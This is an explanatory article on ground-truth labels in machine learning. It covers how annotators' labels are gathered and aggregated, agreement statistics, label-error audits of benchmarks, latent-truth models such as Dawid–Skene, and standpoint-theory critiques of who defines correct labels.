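# Ground-Truth Labels: Whose Standpoint They Encode and How Annotator Disagreement Is Handled

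## How labelled datasets are made and what "ground truth" means

Supervised machine learning builds software from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a label for the answer the software should produce, such as "cat", "spam" or "malignant". Developers train a model on some of these pairs and hold back others to test it. "Ground truth" is the usual name for the labels that a dataset treats as correct in training or testing.

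Labels sometimes come from an instrument, but very often they come from people, called annotators. Annotators work from categories and instructions written by the requester, which is the company, agency or research group that commissions the labels. Annotators given the same item and instructions often choose different labels, so a requester who wants one label per item has to resolve the differences. Machine learning researchers, and the social scientists who study them, disagree about whether the resulting label should be called "truth" and whose idea of a correct answer it reflects.

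### From post to gold label

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 540,000 tweets to check how consistently Twitter enforced its own ban on hate speech. It is the largest manual annotation effort in hate speech research. An invented post such as "Journalists are vermin, the lot of them" could have entered the dataset if someone had published it on Twitter on 21 September 2022.

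The requester first decides what to collect. Tonneau and colleagues sampled from all public tweets posted on a single day. For each of eight languages, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 weighted towards those that quickly attracted likes and replies. They drew matching samples for four countries where English dominates. On average, 0.29% of tweets in the random language samples were hateful. For *MexHat*, a collection of YouTube clips in Mexican Spanish, Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026) instead searched for hateful material, using lists of slurs and hand-picked channels. About 15% of their 1,378 clips were labelled hate speech. A model tested on *MexHat* would be given hateful material about fifty times as often as one tested on the random tweets, though the platforms and definitions also differ.

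The next step is to define the categories. Tonneau and colleagues wanted to hold Twitter to its own policy, so they took their rule from it. "Hate" meant promoting violence against, or directly attacking, a group defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Abuse aimed at anyone else was "offensive", and everything else was "neutral". A fixed list of options like this is called a label taxonomy. Journalists are not among the six kinds of protected group, so the invented post is "offensive", a label the taxonomy has almost entirely determined before any annotator reads the post.

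Annotators also need guidelines. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) distinguishes the annotation scheme, which defines the labels, from the guidelines, which describe how to decide when each label applies. Guidelines are seldom complete from the start. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), which sorts hate speech into five types such as stereotype and conspiracy theory, reports substantial disagreement in a pilot on 500 samples. The annotators then debated the contentious cases, and the written guidelines came out of those debates. Any agreement a team reaches after such a process is partly negotiated.

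For the labelling, Tonneau and colleagues employed 36 trained annotators, three for each language or country, at 5 to 24 US dollars an hour. All were native or near-native speakers. Three of them read each tweet independently and had to apply Twitter's rule even if they would have drawn the line elsewhere. This is called prescriptive annotation, as opposed to descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own judgment.

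To check quality, the researchers hid four posts with known answers in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed one had to redo the batch. Two of the four came from older hate speech datasets and tested the main task. The paper's first author had verified the answers. This check catches annotators who have stopped paying attention, but it will not reveal a fault in the labelling rule, because the answer key follows the same rule.

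The three labels for each tweet were then combined into one, a step known as aggregation. The majority label was used, and where all three annotators differed, they discussed the tweet. The first author also reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hate, and corrected the label where it did not fit the policy. The final label is called the gold label. Every tweet in the hate class therefore reflects one person's reading of Twitter's policy. This is a sensible way to make labels consistent, but it means they do not simply record the annotators' consensus. Majority voting is standard. Among the 591 dataset papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed, only three datasets reported the main statistical alternative, a latent-truth model, which estimates a hidden correct label for each item together with each annotator's error rates.

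The rule used to merge annotators' answers into a single label can greatly change both the labels and the measured performance of a system tested on them. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) asked three annotators per post whether it contained hate speech, with "yes", "unsure" and "no" as the options, and then merged the same answers under several rules. A majority rule labelled 50% of the English posts hateful. A lenient rule, which leaned towards "not hateful" in borderline cases, labelled 27% hateful, and a severe rule, which leaned the other way, labelled 64%. The detection system's output was the same each time, but its precision on English, meaning the share of the posts it flagged that the gold label also counted as hateful, was 0.92 against the majority labels, 0.47 against the lenient ones and 0.98 against the severe ones.

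Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante had two annotators label each clip, so a disagreement left no majority. The annotators disagreed on 466 clips, about 34% of the dataset. For those clips, the researchers used the more severe label, with the stated aim of guaranteeing enough examples in each class.

Finally, a developer trains a model on one part of the labelled data and scores it on another. *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* treats this double use as central to how algorithms get made. In MexHat, 824 clips were used for training and 278 for the final test, on which the best model reached 57% accuracy. The requester's choices affect both what the model learns and what counts as a mistake. Tonneau and colleagues trained no model, but used their labels to measure how much of the hate speech Twitter had removed after five months and to score existing classifiers. Flagging the post about journalists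 as hate would have counted as a false alarm, and false alarms of this sort were the main source of error. Merely offensive tweets made up 38% of the half per cent of tweets that the classifiers rated most hateful.

Human annotators also have trouble telling "hate" from "offensive". In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that 42.6% of all disagreement in HateXplain, another hate speech dataset, was between those two labels. Their model, trained on majority labels, was right on about 80% of the posts where annotators had agreed and about 58% of those where they had not. Part of that drop is unsurprising, because at least one annotator rejected the gold label on each split post. They object that the model learns to be certain where the annotators were not.

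### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is a measure of how often annotators give the same label to the same item. A raw percentage flatters them. Two people who answer "not hateful" almost every time will agree on most posts even if neither reads any. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such statistics, gives the formula as

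κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts like this:

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hateful** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: not hateful** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

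They agree on 20 + 60 posts, so Pₒ is 0.80. Each labels 30% of the posts "hateful". If they kept those rates but assigned labels at random, both would choose "hateful" for 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the posts and "not hateful" for 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Pₑ is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

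By a widely used convention, 0.52 counts as "moderate", though James notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted. A score of 0.52 is ordinary for hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues obtained 0.50 with Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. Their scores ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish, although every team applied the same policy. The MexHat annotators reached 0.416 on a variant that penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

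Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on almost every item, if one category is rare. Tonneau and colleagues also had annotators mark scams, and raw agreement exceeded 97% while kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages. With so few scams, chance alone would produce almost all of that agreement, and a few disputed tweets are enough to make kappa low. A low kappa may therefore reflect the rarity of the category as much as the extent of disagreement.

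The agreement score also doesn't explain why annotators disagree. In the worked example, the two annotators disagree on 20 posts, and the score would be 0.52 whether one of them was careless, the posts were ambiguous, or they held different opinions about where hatred begins. Klie and colleagues point out that high agreement shows the process is reliable, which is necessary for good labels but not sufficient. Annotators can agree perfectly while following a poor definition.

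### Where the term came from

"Ground truth" entered science through aerial photography. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced the modern sense to American military reconnaissance. Declassified CIA documents from January and February 1964 use the term for the actual conditions at a target seen from the air. One defines it in a footnote, but others use it without comment, so it was probably already in use, though Woodhouse found no conclusive first use. Collecting ground truth meant sending people to the site to record the weather, photograph the target and analyse the exposed materials. By 1965 the term had reached civilian remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. It later spread to other fields, and Woodhouse counted about 6,000 articles that use it in remote sensing and more than 22,000 in computer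 science and engineering.

As early as 1972, Roger Hoffer observed in a NASA report that errors in field data had sometimes made the "truth" false, and he suggested "surface observations" as a better name. Woodhouse argues from measurement theory that what remote sensing calls ground truth is an "accepted reference value", usually one from a method that people trust more. Under the international standard on accuracy, measurers compare their results with such a value when nobody can know the true value exactly. Woodhouse makes an exception for crop mapping, where someone can walk into the field and look at what is growing.

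A surveyor can inspect the crop that a satellite image is meant to identify, but an annotator labelling hate speech reads the same words that the model will process. Annotators often know slang or local politics that the model may not, but their labels are interpretations of a post rather than independent measurements of its hatefulness. What counts as wheat also doesn't depend on the map's purpose, whereas Twitter's policy determined what counts as "hate" in the Twitter dataset. Florian Jaton, who studies how computer scientists build such datasets, concluded that "we get the algorithms of our ground truths". *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) interprets this to mean that this sort of truth does not exist outside the problem somebody has formulated.

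The change affects some human labels more than others. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four pictures of animals. Annotators will typically all agree on whether each picture shows a cat or a dog, but they will disagree about whether the animal is calm, neutral or playful. The old sense of "ground truth" fits the species labels fairly well but hardly fits the mood labels at all.

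### What it means to say that labels encode a standpoint

A standpoint, in this debate, is the set of purposes, values and social position from which someone decides what counts as a correct label. The statement that labels encode one can mean at least three things, and arguments about ground truth often slide from one to another:

1. Other reasonable people, setting the same task, would have produced different labels.
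2. The difference follows the purposes or the social position of whoever set the task.
3. The labels are therefore wrong, or unfair to somebody.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that the first claim holds for all ground truth. In one of their examples, a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74% accuracy. Investigators then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, and a new model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. A team choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide which distinctions matter for the rover and how much error to accept. The example shows that the first claim can hold without the third, since the labels could have been different but nobody was wronged or misinformed.

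Differences in purpose explain much of the disagreement over the post about journalists. Liartis and colleagues include occupation among their twelve identity characteristics, so the post is hate speech under their definition. Their system is meant to show users why a phrase demeans a group, and a broad list suits that purpose. If Tonneau and colleagues had used the same list, they would have faulted Twitter for not enforcing a rule it did not have. This comparison supports the second claim about purposes but provides no evidence about social position. Testing that would require many requesters or annotators from different backgrounds.

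To call a label wrong or unfair, a critic must identify a fact it misstates, a use it does not fit, or a person whose claim the requester should have heard. The mushroom dataset that Högberg and colleagues discuss is a borderline case. Its makers sorted species into edible and poisonous, and put those of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. This is prudent for foragers, but some of the labels may be false, which matters to anyone studying toxins. Later users cannot correct for this because the dataset does not record which species were doubtful. The MexHat tie-break is easier to criticise because a shortage of examples is not evidence of what a clip contains.

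People respond to these claims with four different views of ground truth. The traditional view is that each item has a correct label, that disagreement is error, and that the gold label is the best available estimate of the truth. A more political view is that whoever pays for the labels imposes them. *Whose Truth?* (Miceli, 2022) argues for this view, drawing on a study of outsourcing firms where data workers produce labels under precarious conditions. Others accept that the requester decides and consider this legitimate if the requester states the rule openly, much as Twitter published the policy that Tonneau and colleagues applied. Perspectivists hold that several answers to the same item can be valid, and that datasets and models should preserve them.

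## The view that each item has one correct label and disagreement is error

On the traditional view, an item has a correct label whether or not any annotator finds it. A photograph of a snake in ImageNet shows why people find this persuasive. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and researchers still compare image classifiers on its 50,000 validation images, mostly using labels from 2012. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. The snake was labelled "Saharan horned viper". The team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah, which confirmed that the animal was a sidewinder, an American species that non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. The viper label would have been wrong even if every annotator had agreed on it.

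Many items have one correct label, whatever annotators think. A tumour is malignant or benign, and a proposed solution to an equation either satisfies it or does not. If two annotators give incompatible labels to such an item, at least one of them is mistaken.

In medicine, requesters often deal with such mistakes through expert adjudication. Several specialists read the same scan independently, and where they differ, they discuss the case or a senior colleague decides. This makes sense when the patient either has the condition or doesn't, and a biopsy or the later course of the disease may show who was right. Adjudication also avoids a weakness of majority voting, in which two novices who make the same mistake outvote the one expert who doesn't. It doesn't guarantee a correct label, since specialists with the same training may share a blind spot, and many psychiatric diagnoses have no laboratory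 test that could settle a dispute.

Annotators also make mistakes that do not reflect a point of view. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. Differences between social groups cannot explain why one person answers the same question in two ways, though some annotators may have been undecided about a borderline item. The survey also lists fatigue, unclear guidelines and annotators who give poor answers to maximise their pay as sources of error.

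### Audits of well-known test sets

Researchers long worried about errors in training labels but assumed that test labels were correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the test labels of ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used an algorithm to flag items whose label conflicted with a trained model's confident prediction. They then showed flagged items to five crowd workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five confirmed it. About half of the flagged labels failed this check. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten datasets, and about 6% (2,916 images) in ImageNet's validation set.

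These figures cover more than plain mistakes. The workers agreed on a single replacement label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet images. For another 597, most of them thought that both the original label and the suggested alternative applied, and for 598 no answer won a majority. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 "errors". A review that divides five readers may be mixed, and neither label would then describe it well.

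Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found the same mixture of error and ambiguity in tests for language models. Land adapted a statistical method from exam design to flag suspicious items from the pattern of models' answers. Of the flagged items, 81% were "mislabeled or subjective", compared with 3% of the rest. Land traced the faults to mechanical labelling rules, errors copied from older datasets, and ambiguous items with no defensible single answer. The first two causes fit the view that each item has one correct label, but the ambiguous items are counterexamples to it.

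Volkov and colleagues got a fuller picture of ImageNet by relabelling it with annotators who looked at every image, flagged or not. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images have several valid labels, such as a picture of a desk with a computer mouse, a keyboard and a phone on it. The original dataset keeps only one label for each image, usually chosen according to the search term that had retrieved it.

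The team had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance but could not. They first asked annotators to mark every object in each picture, but the answers depended on how hard each person looked, so they limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. They also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The snake's species does not depend on the guidelines, but whether a toy gun should be labeled "gun" has no correct answer until someone decides what the class is for. Even for photographs, some disagreements are about the definition, and checking the facts more carefully will not resolve them.

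*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares this relabelling with an earlier one from 2020. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The remaining 14% exceeds the 11.1% of labels that Guo counted as wrong under the newer relabelling. Both efforts certainly removed real mistakes, but the estimated error rate evidently depends on who does the correcting.

Label errors tend to collect in difficult tests. Researchers often build a harder test by keeping the items that current models get wrong, but a correct answer also counts as wrong if the label is wrong. Guo examined the 1,892 validation images that every one of 66 image classifiers missed. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% carried a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of item a hard test is meant to contain.

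Programming tests have had the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of software repair tasks that uses automated tests as the ground truth for whether a solution is right. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected working solutions.

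Subject experts can repair many such faults. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Outside experts checked each question and answer, and the team compared the answer with repeated attempts by several language models. Where an item looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a third group adjudicated. This second stage covered biomedicine, mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science, where experts can check answers most reliably. The team confirmed 668 items as published and repaired 1,143 others. Eight language models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been faulty. Some of the gain comes from clearer questions rather than corrected answers.

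The other 689 items, more than a quarter of the exam, remained uncertain. Some needed specialists the team did not have, some rested on unstated assumptions, and on others the experts disagreed. Holders of the traditional view can say that these questions have correct answers that nobody has yet established. This is plausible for an open problem in physics but much less so for a question that omits a necessary assumption, because different assumptions would make different answers correct.

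### What wrong labels do to rankings and to models

Wrong test labels often leave the ranking of models unchanged. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another set of photographs, the models they tested kept the same ranking. They calculated that ResNet-18, a small image classifier, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels only if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%. Guo found a similar result for ImageNet-Hard, a test built from images that a strong classifier could not identify. Of the pictures it took from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers, but after a strict correction none of the ten best models moved more than two places. All the models lose points on the same mislabelled items, so their ranking can stay the same even when their scores are too low.

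The ranking of models is more fragile when the best ones make few mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that errs on 30% of items loses most of its points through its own errors, but most of the apparent failures of a model that errs on 3% are due to wrong labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that has reached this stage. The task is to choose the dictionary sense that a word has in a given sentence, for instance whether "study" means the activity of investigating or the resulting report.

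Three professional lexicographers independently reviewed 363 suspicious items out of 4,917. The team changed a label only when at least two lexicographers chose the same new sense, which resulted in 211 changes. SANDWiCH, a system trained specifically for the task, had beaten OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 by 86.6% to 85.4% on the test's original labels, but GPT-5.5 won by 95.6% to 85.2% on the corrected ones.

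The selection method favoured GPT-5.5 somewhat, because an item reached the lexicographers only if at least six of eight versions of that model disagreed with its label. But the original answer key had ranked the two systems wrongly, and the selection method does not explain the reversal. GPT-5.5 was already ahead, by 91.8% to 86.1%, under an earlier human correction from 2022. Claude Fable 5, which the rival developer Anthropic released after the items had been selected, gained almost as much from the lexicographers' changes as GPT-5.5 did.

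Philippov and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect training. They had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, a corpus of 226,036 labelled words used to train older systems on the task, and it changed the labels on 21% of them. They then retrained three older systems, changing only the labels. All three scored 2.4 to 3.4 points higher on the original test, which kept its human-written labels. If GPT-5.5 had only replaced one arbitrary convention with another, the scores should have fallen.

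The improvement came entirely from words used in a sense other than the first one listed in the dictionary. The retrained systems did slightly worse on words used in their first sense. One would expect this if the original annotators had made the common mistake of picking the first option too readily.

However, Philippov and colleagues removed 29 items because the three lexicographers chose three different senses, and another 27 because at least two of them could not answer. The lexicographers' agreement across all the reviewed items was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537. Agreement rose when the researchers merged closely related senses, which suggests that many of the disputes came from the dictionary's fine distinctions and not from careless reading.

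### How the Dawid–Skene model estimates a hidden label

Expert review is expensive, and many requesters have only the annotators' answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates from those answers alone. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different things. Many later latent-truth models build on their method.

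The model starts from a simple account of how labels come about. Each item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each possible label is the true one for a certain share of items, called its prevalence. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that this person will give each label when the truth is one thing or another. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, use an example with two categories, which could be two senses of a word. This is the confusion matrix of their first annotator:

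| | Annotator chooses sense 1 | Annotator chooses sense 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth is sense 1** | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Truth is sense 2** | 0.40 | 0.60 |

This annotator recognises sense 1 fairly well but mistakes sense 2 for it 40% of the time. A single accuracy figure would hide that tendency. The model also assumes that, given the true label, annotators err independently of one another.

If the prevalences and matrices are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible true label:

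P(truth is k, given the labels) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here πₖ is the prevalence of label k, yⱼ is the label that annotator j gave, and θⱼ(k, yⱼ) is the probability that annotator j gives that label when the true label is k. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose sense 1 has a prevalence of 0.2 and sense 2 a prevalence of 0.8. The first two annotators choose sense 1, and the third chooses sense 2. When the truth is sense 1, they give these answers with probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.10. When it is sense 2, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80. The calculation is then:

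- Sense 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Sense 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

After scaling, sense 2 has a probability of 0.89, although two of the three annotators voted against it. Overruling the majority is reasonable here because sense 2 is four times as common as sense 1, the first two annotators often mistake sense 2 for sense 1, and the third rarely mistakes sense 1 for sense 2.

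In practice, nobody knows the matrices at the start. Estimating them requires the true labels, and estimating the true labels requires the matrices. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two:

1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each label occurs and how often each annotator departs from it. This gives the prevalences and the confusion matrices.
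3. Use Bayes' rule with these figures to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting the counts by the new probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

Dawid and Skene called the algorithm a "slow but sure" way of finding the estimates. It is still used, and the data-labelling company Toloka documents an implementation in its Crowd-Kit software.

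The model has advantages over voting. It estimates how certain each label is, which an agreement statistic such as kappa cannot do. It gives no weight to annotators whose answers don't depend on the item, but can still use the answers of those whose mistakes are consistent. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to crowdsourced word senses, with up to 25 annotators per sentence. They obtained highly certain labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as with the conventional approach.

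They also note that if too many annotators consistently give the wrong answer, the model cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. It infers the truth only from the pattern of agreement among annotators, which is a problem when they disagree for reasons other than error.

### When two groups draw the line in different places

Suppose a requester asks whether posts are toxic, and the annotators belong to two groups, A and B. Within each group everyone agrees, but the groups differ over, say, slurs that friends use jokingly with one another. They label 100 posts as follows:

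| Number of posts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | toxic | toxic |
| 40 | not toxic | not toxic |
| 20 | toxic | not toxic |

Three annotators from A and two from B label every post. A majority vote labels the 20 disputed posts toxic, bringing the number of toxic posts to 60. Against these provisional labels, A's annotators have made no mistakes, while B's have missed 20 of the 60 toxic posts, or a third. When the algorithm recalculates the labels using these error rates, the disputed posts are again labeled toxic, so the estimates stop changing, and the model has classified B's annotators as people who often miss toxicity.

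This estimate affects later posts. Imagine that one A annotator labels a new post toxic and two B annotators do not. A majority vote would make it not toxic. To apply the model, set A's error rates and B's false alarm rate at 1%, because an error rate of exactly zero would let a single label settle the matter. B's rate of missed toxic posts stays at a third. The calculation is:

- Toxic: 0.60 × 0.99 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 0.0660
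- Not toxic: 0.40 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0039

The probability that the post is toxic is 0.0660 / (0.0660 + 0.0039), or about 94%. With these figures, it would take five annotators from B to outweigh one from A.

If the requester had hired three people from B and two from A, the same opinions about the same posts would have produced the opposite result. The model would have labeled 40 posts toxic and estimated a false alarm rate of one third for A's annotators, because they flagged 20 of the other 60. If there is a fact about which posts are toxic, it cannot depend on whom the requester recruited.

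A defender of the traditional view can reply that B may be mistaken. If the guidelines count joking slurs as toxic, B's annotators have misapplied them, and it is right for the model to discount their answers. This reply is fair for any task with a clear rule, such as the Twitter policy that Tonneau and colleagues had their annotators follow. But the labels, like an agreement score, do not show whether B's annotators overlooked the slurs or judged them harmless. The requester would need other evidence to find out, such as the annotators' reasons or their answers to the same posts a week later. The model uses no such evidence and is built on the assumption that disagreement is error.

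### Later models and what they still assume

Statisticians and computer scientists have since relaxed several of the model's assumptions. Xu and Jurgens describe one line of work that adds the difficulty of the item. In a common version, the probability that an annotator answers correctly is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃᵇ), where a is the annotator's ability and b is how easy the item is. On a very hard item, b is close to zero and even an able annotator does little better than a coin toss. Mistakes on items that many people get wrong therefore lower an annotator's score less. In the example, such a model could treat the 20 disputed posts as hard and so give B's annotators a better score. The model would still rest on the assumption that each post is either toxic or not, and that one of the groups had got it wrong.

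A more direct answer is to let the groups have different correct labels, as the model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does. The requester specifies which subgroup each annotator belongs to, and the model assumes that each item has one correct label per subgroup. It also assumes that an annotator either gives the subgroup's label or "spams", which means answering from a personal habit unrelated to the item. The model estimates the subgroups' labels together with how often each annotator spams. Applied to the 100 posts, it would find 60 toxic posts for A and 40 for B, without rating either group as incompetent.

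Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups differed on more items, five older methods, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's model, recovered fewer of the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of the answers for both groups. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes a single correct label. A requester relying on MACE could therefore dismiss good annotators as bad ones. However, the simulation was a favourable test because the researchers generated the data under NUTMEG's own assumptions.

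The method also needs enough people from each group. In the simulations, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority that made up 30% of the annotators. For a minority of 10%, even 15 labels per item gave lower accuracy.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from annotators whose gender, age, race and education were known. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than classifiers trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the unmerged ratings. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that disagreement about offensiveness did not follow demographic lines in these data. The examples they read included disputes over whether an encouraging remark is offensive if it contains a vulgar word, which people of the same age or gender can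 easily disagree about.

NUTMEG still assumes that each item has one correct label within each subgroup. If a few members of B sided with A about joking slurs, the model would treat their answers as spam, much as the older model did with the whole of B. The result also depends on how the requester divides people up. Ivey and colleagues ran the model separately for gender, age, race and education, so the "correct" label for one annotator could differ between runs. A website deciding whether to remove a post would still need to choose whose answer to follow. Models that predict each annotator's labels separately don't assume a shared answer, but they may learn people's mistakes along with their opinions.

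## The view that labels are imposed by those who commission them

When two groups of annotators give different answers, somebody has to decide which answer counts. In commercial labelling it is usually the company paying for the labels. Some social scientists think this matters more than any mistakes the annotators make, because the annotators' own views barely reach the dataset. Their argument has four steps:

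1. Requesters choose categories to suit a purpose, usually a product they want to sell.
2. Annotators who are unsure about an item ask their superiors, and the requester has the final say.
3. Everyone involved judges the quality of the labels by how well they match what the requester expects.
4. The dataset therefore carries the requester's reading of the world, even where the annotators would have read it differently.

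Interviews and instruction documents support each premise. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) describe a task in which annotators judged whether social media posts were "building awareness". The requester meant awareness of things like brands and products, so personal and political posts did not count. An engineer at a German computer vision company told them that engineers there turn a client's business requirements into labels. The engineer defined noise, the usual word for errors in data, as "what doesn't fit your guidelines".

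For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) asked a reviewer at a labelling firm what happens when annotators are unsure about an item. The annotators ask the reviewer, who asks the team leader, who asks the quality department, which asks the client. The researchers also asked people at several firms what "quality" meant, and they all gave much the same answer, that it meant doing what the client expects.

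None of this is objectionable in itself. Tonneau and colleagues also had annotators apply a rule they had not written, and any requester who wants consistent labels must do something similar. The argument becomes a criticism only with the further claims that the requester's categories serve its own interests while passing for neutral description, and that annotators follow them because they cannot risk objecting.

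### The social theory behind the argument

Miceli and her co-authors take the idea of categories that pass for neutral from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He used the term "symbolic power" for the authority to impose a way of classifying people and things that others accept as natural. For example, someone with the authority to draw a border between two regions decides where it runs, and people later treat it as part of the landscape. This works only if people recognise the authority as legitimate and overlook the fact that the line could have run elsewhere. Bourdieu called such classifications "arbitrary" because they depend on the interests of the powerful, not because anyone picked them at random.

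In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) argue more broadly that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They consider this inescapable and "not inherently a bad thing", but still an ethical choice. They write that classifications bring advantage to some and suffering to others, and that the people who live with the results often cannot see how the choice was made. If they are right, letting annotators write the taxonomy would change whose view the labels favour, but would not make the labels neutral.

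Philosophers developed standpoint theory to explain how knowledge depends on the knower's position without giving up on truth. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, rejected what she called the "god trick" of seeing everything from nowhere. She argued that all vision has a location, including vision through satellites and microscopes, and that people who admit where they stand become answerable for what they see. But she was equally critical of colleagues who treated scientific claims as only moves in a struggle for power. She wanted "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world", and wrote that it is not enough to show how people constructed everything.

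In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) traced standpoint theory to Hegel's remarks on master and slave, which Marx and his followers developed and feminists adapted in the 1970s. The theory holds that the people at the top of a society organise its activities, but their position limits what they can understand about it. Harding's example, taken from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, is cleaning and the care of children, the old and the sick. The better women do this work, the less men notice that it is work. Harding therefore advised researchers to start from the lives of people at the bottom, where questions arise that do not occur to people at the top. She did not claim that those people are always right or that starting from their lives guarantees an objective result, and she accepted that the answers may lie elsewhere.

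Harding argued that the careful checking in ordinary scientific method can expose a bias that one researcher has and the others lack, but not an assumption that the whole community shares. She therefore thought the usual conception of objectivity too weak, and called her more demanding version "strong objectivity". Her criticism applies directly to labels, because agreement scores cannot expose an assumption that all the annotators share.

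Miceli and Posada describe instructions for labelling road scenes that covered pedestrians sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge, but did not cover people lying down until the requester added a label for them in an update. Someone thinking from the standpoint of a person who sleeps on the street would have included them immediately. The omission is also a fault by the requester's own standards, because a self-driving car that fails to recognise someone lying down could kill them.

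### Three projects in Buenos Aires and Sofia

Miceli and colleagues did fieldwork in June and July 2019 at two firms that label images for other companies. Both practise "impact sourcing", which means hiring poor or vulnerable people and offering clients low prices. The firm in Buenos Aires employed around 200 annotators and similar workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of 1.70 US dollars an hour. The firm in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

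The researchers watched people work, sometimes joined in, and held 24 interviews. Some were with managers of larger labelling firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and others were with staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images. The researchers then sorted passages from the transcripts and field notes by theme, and chose "imposition of meaning" as the theme that tied the others together.

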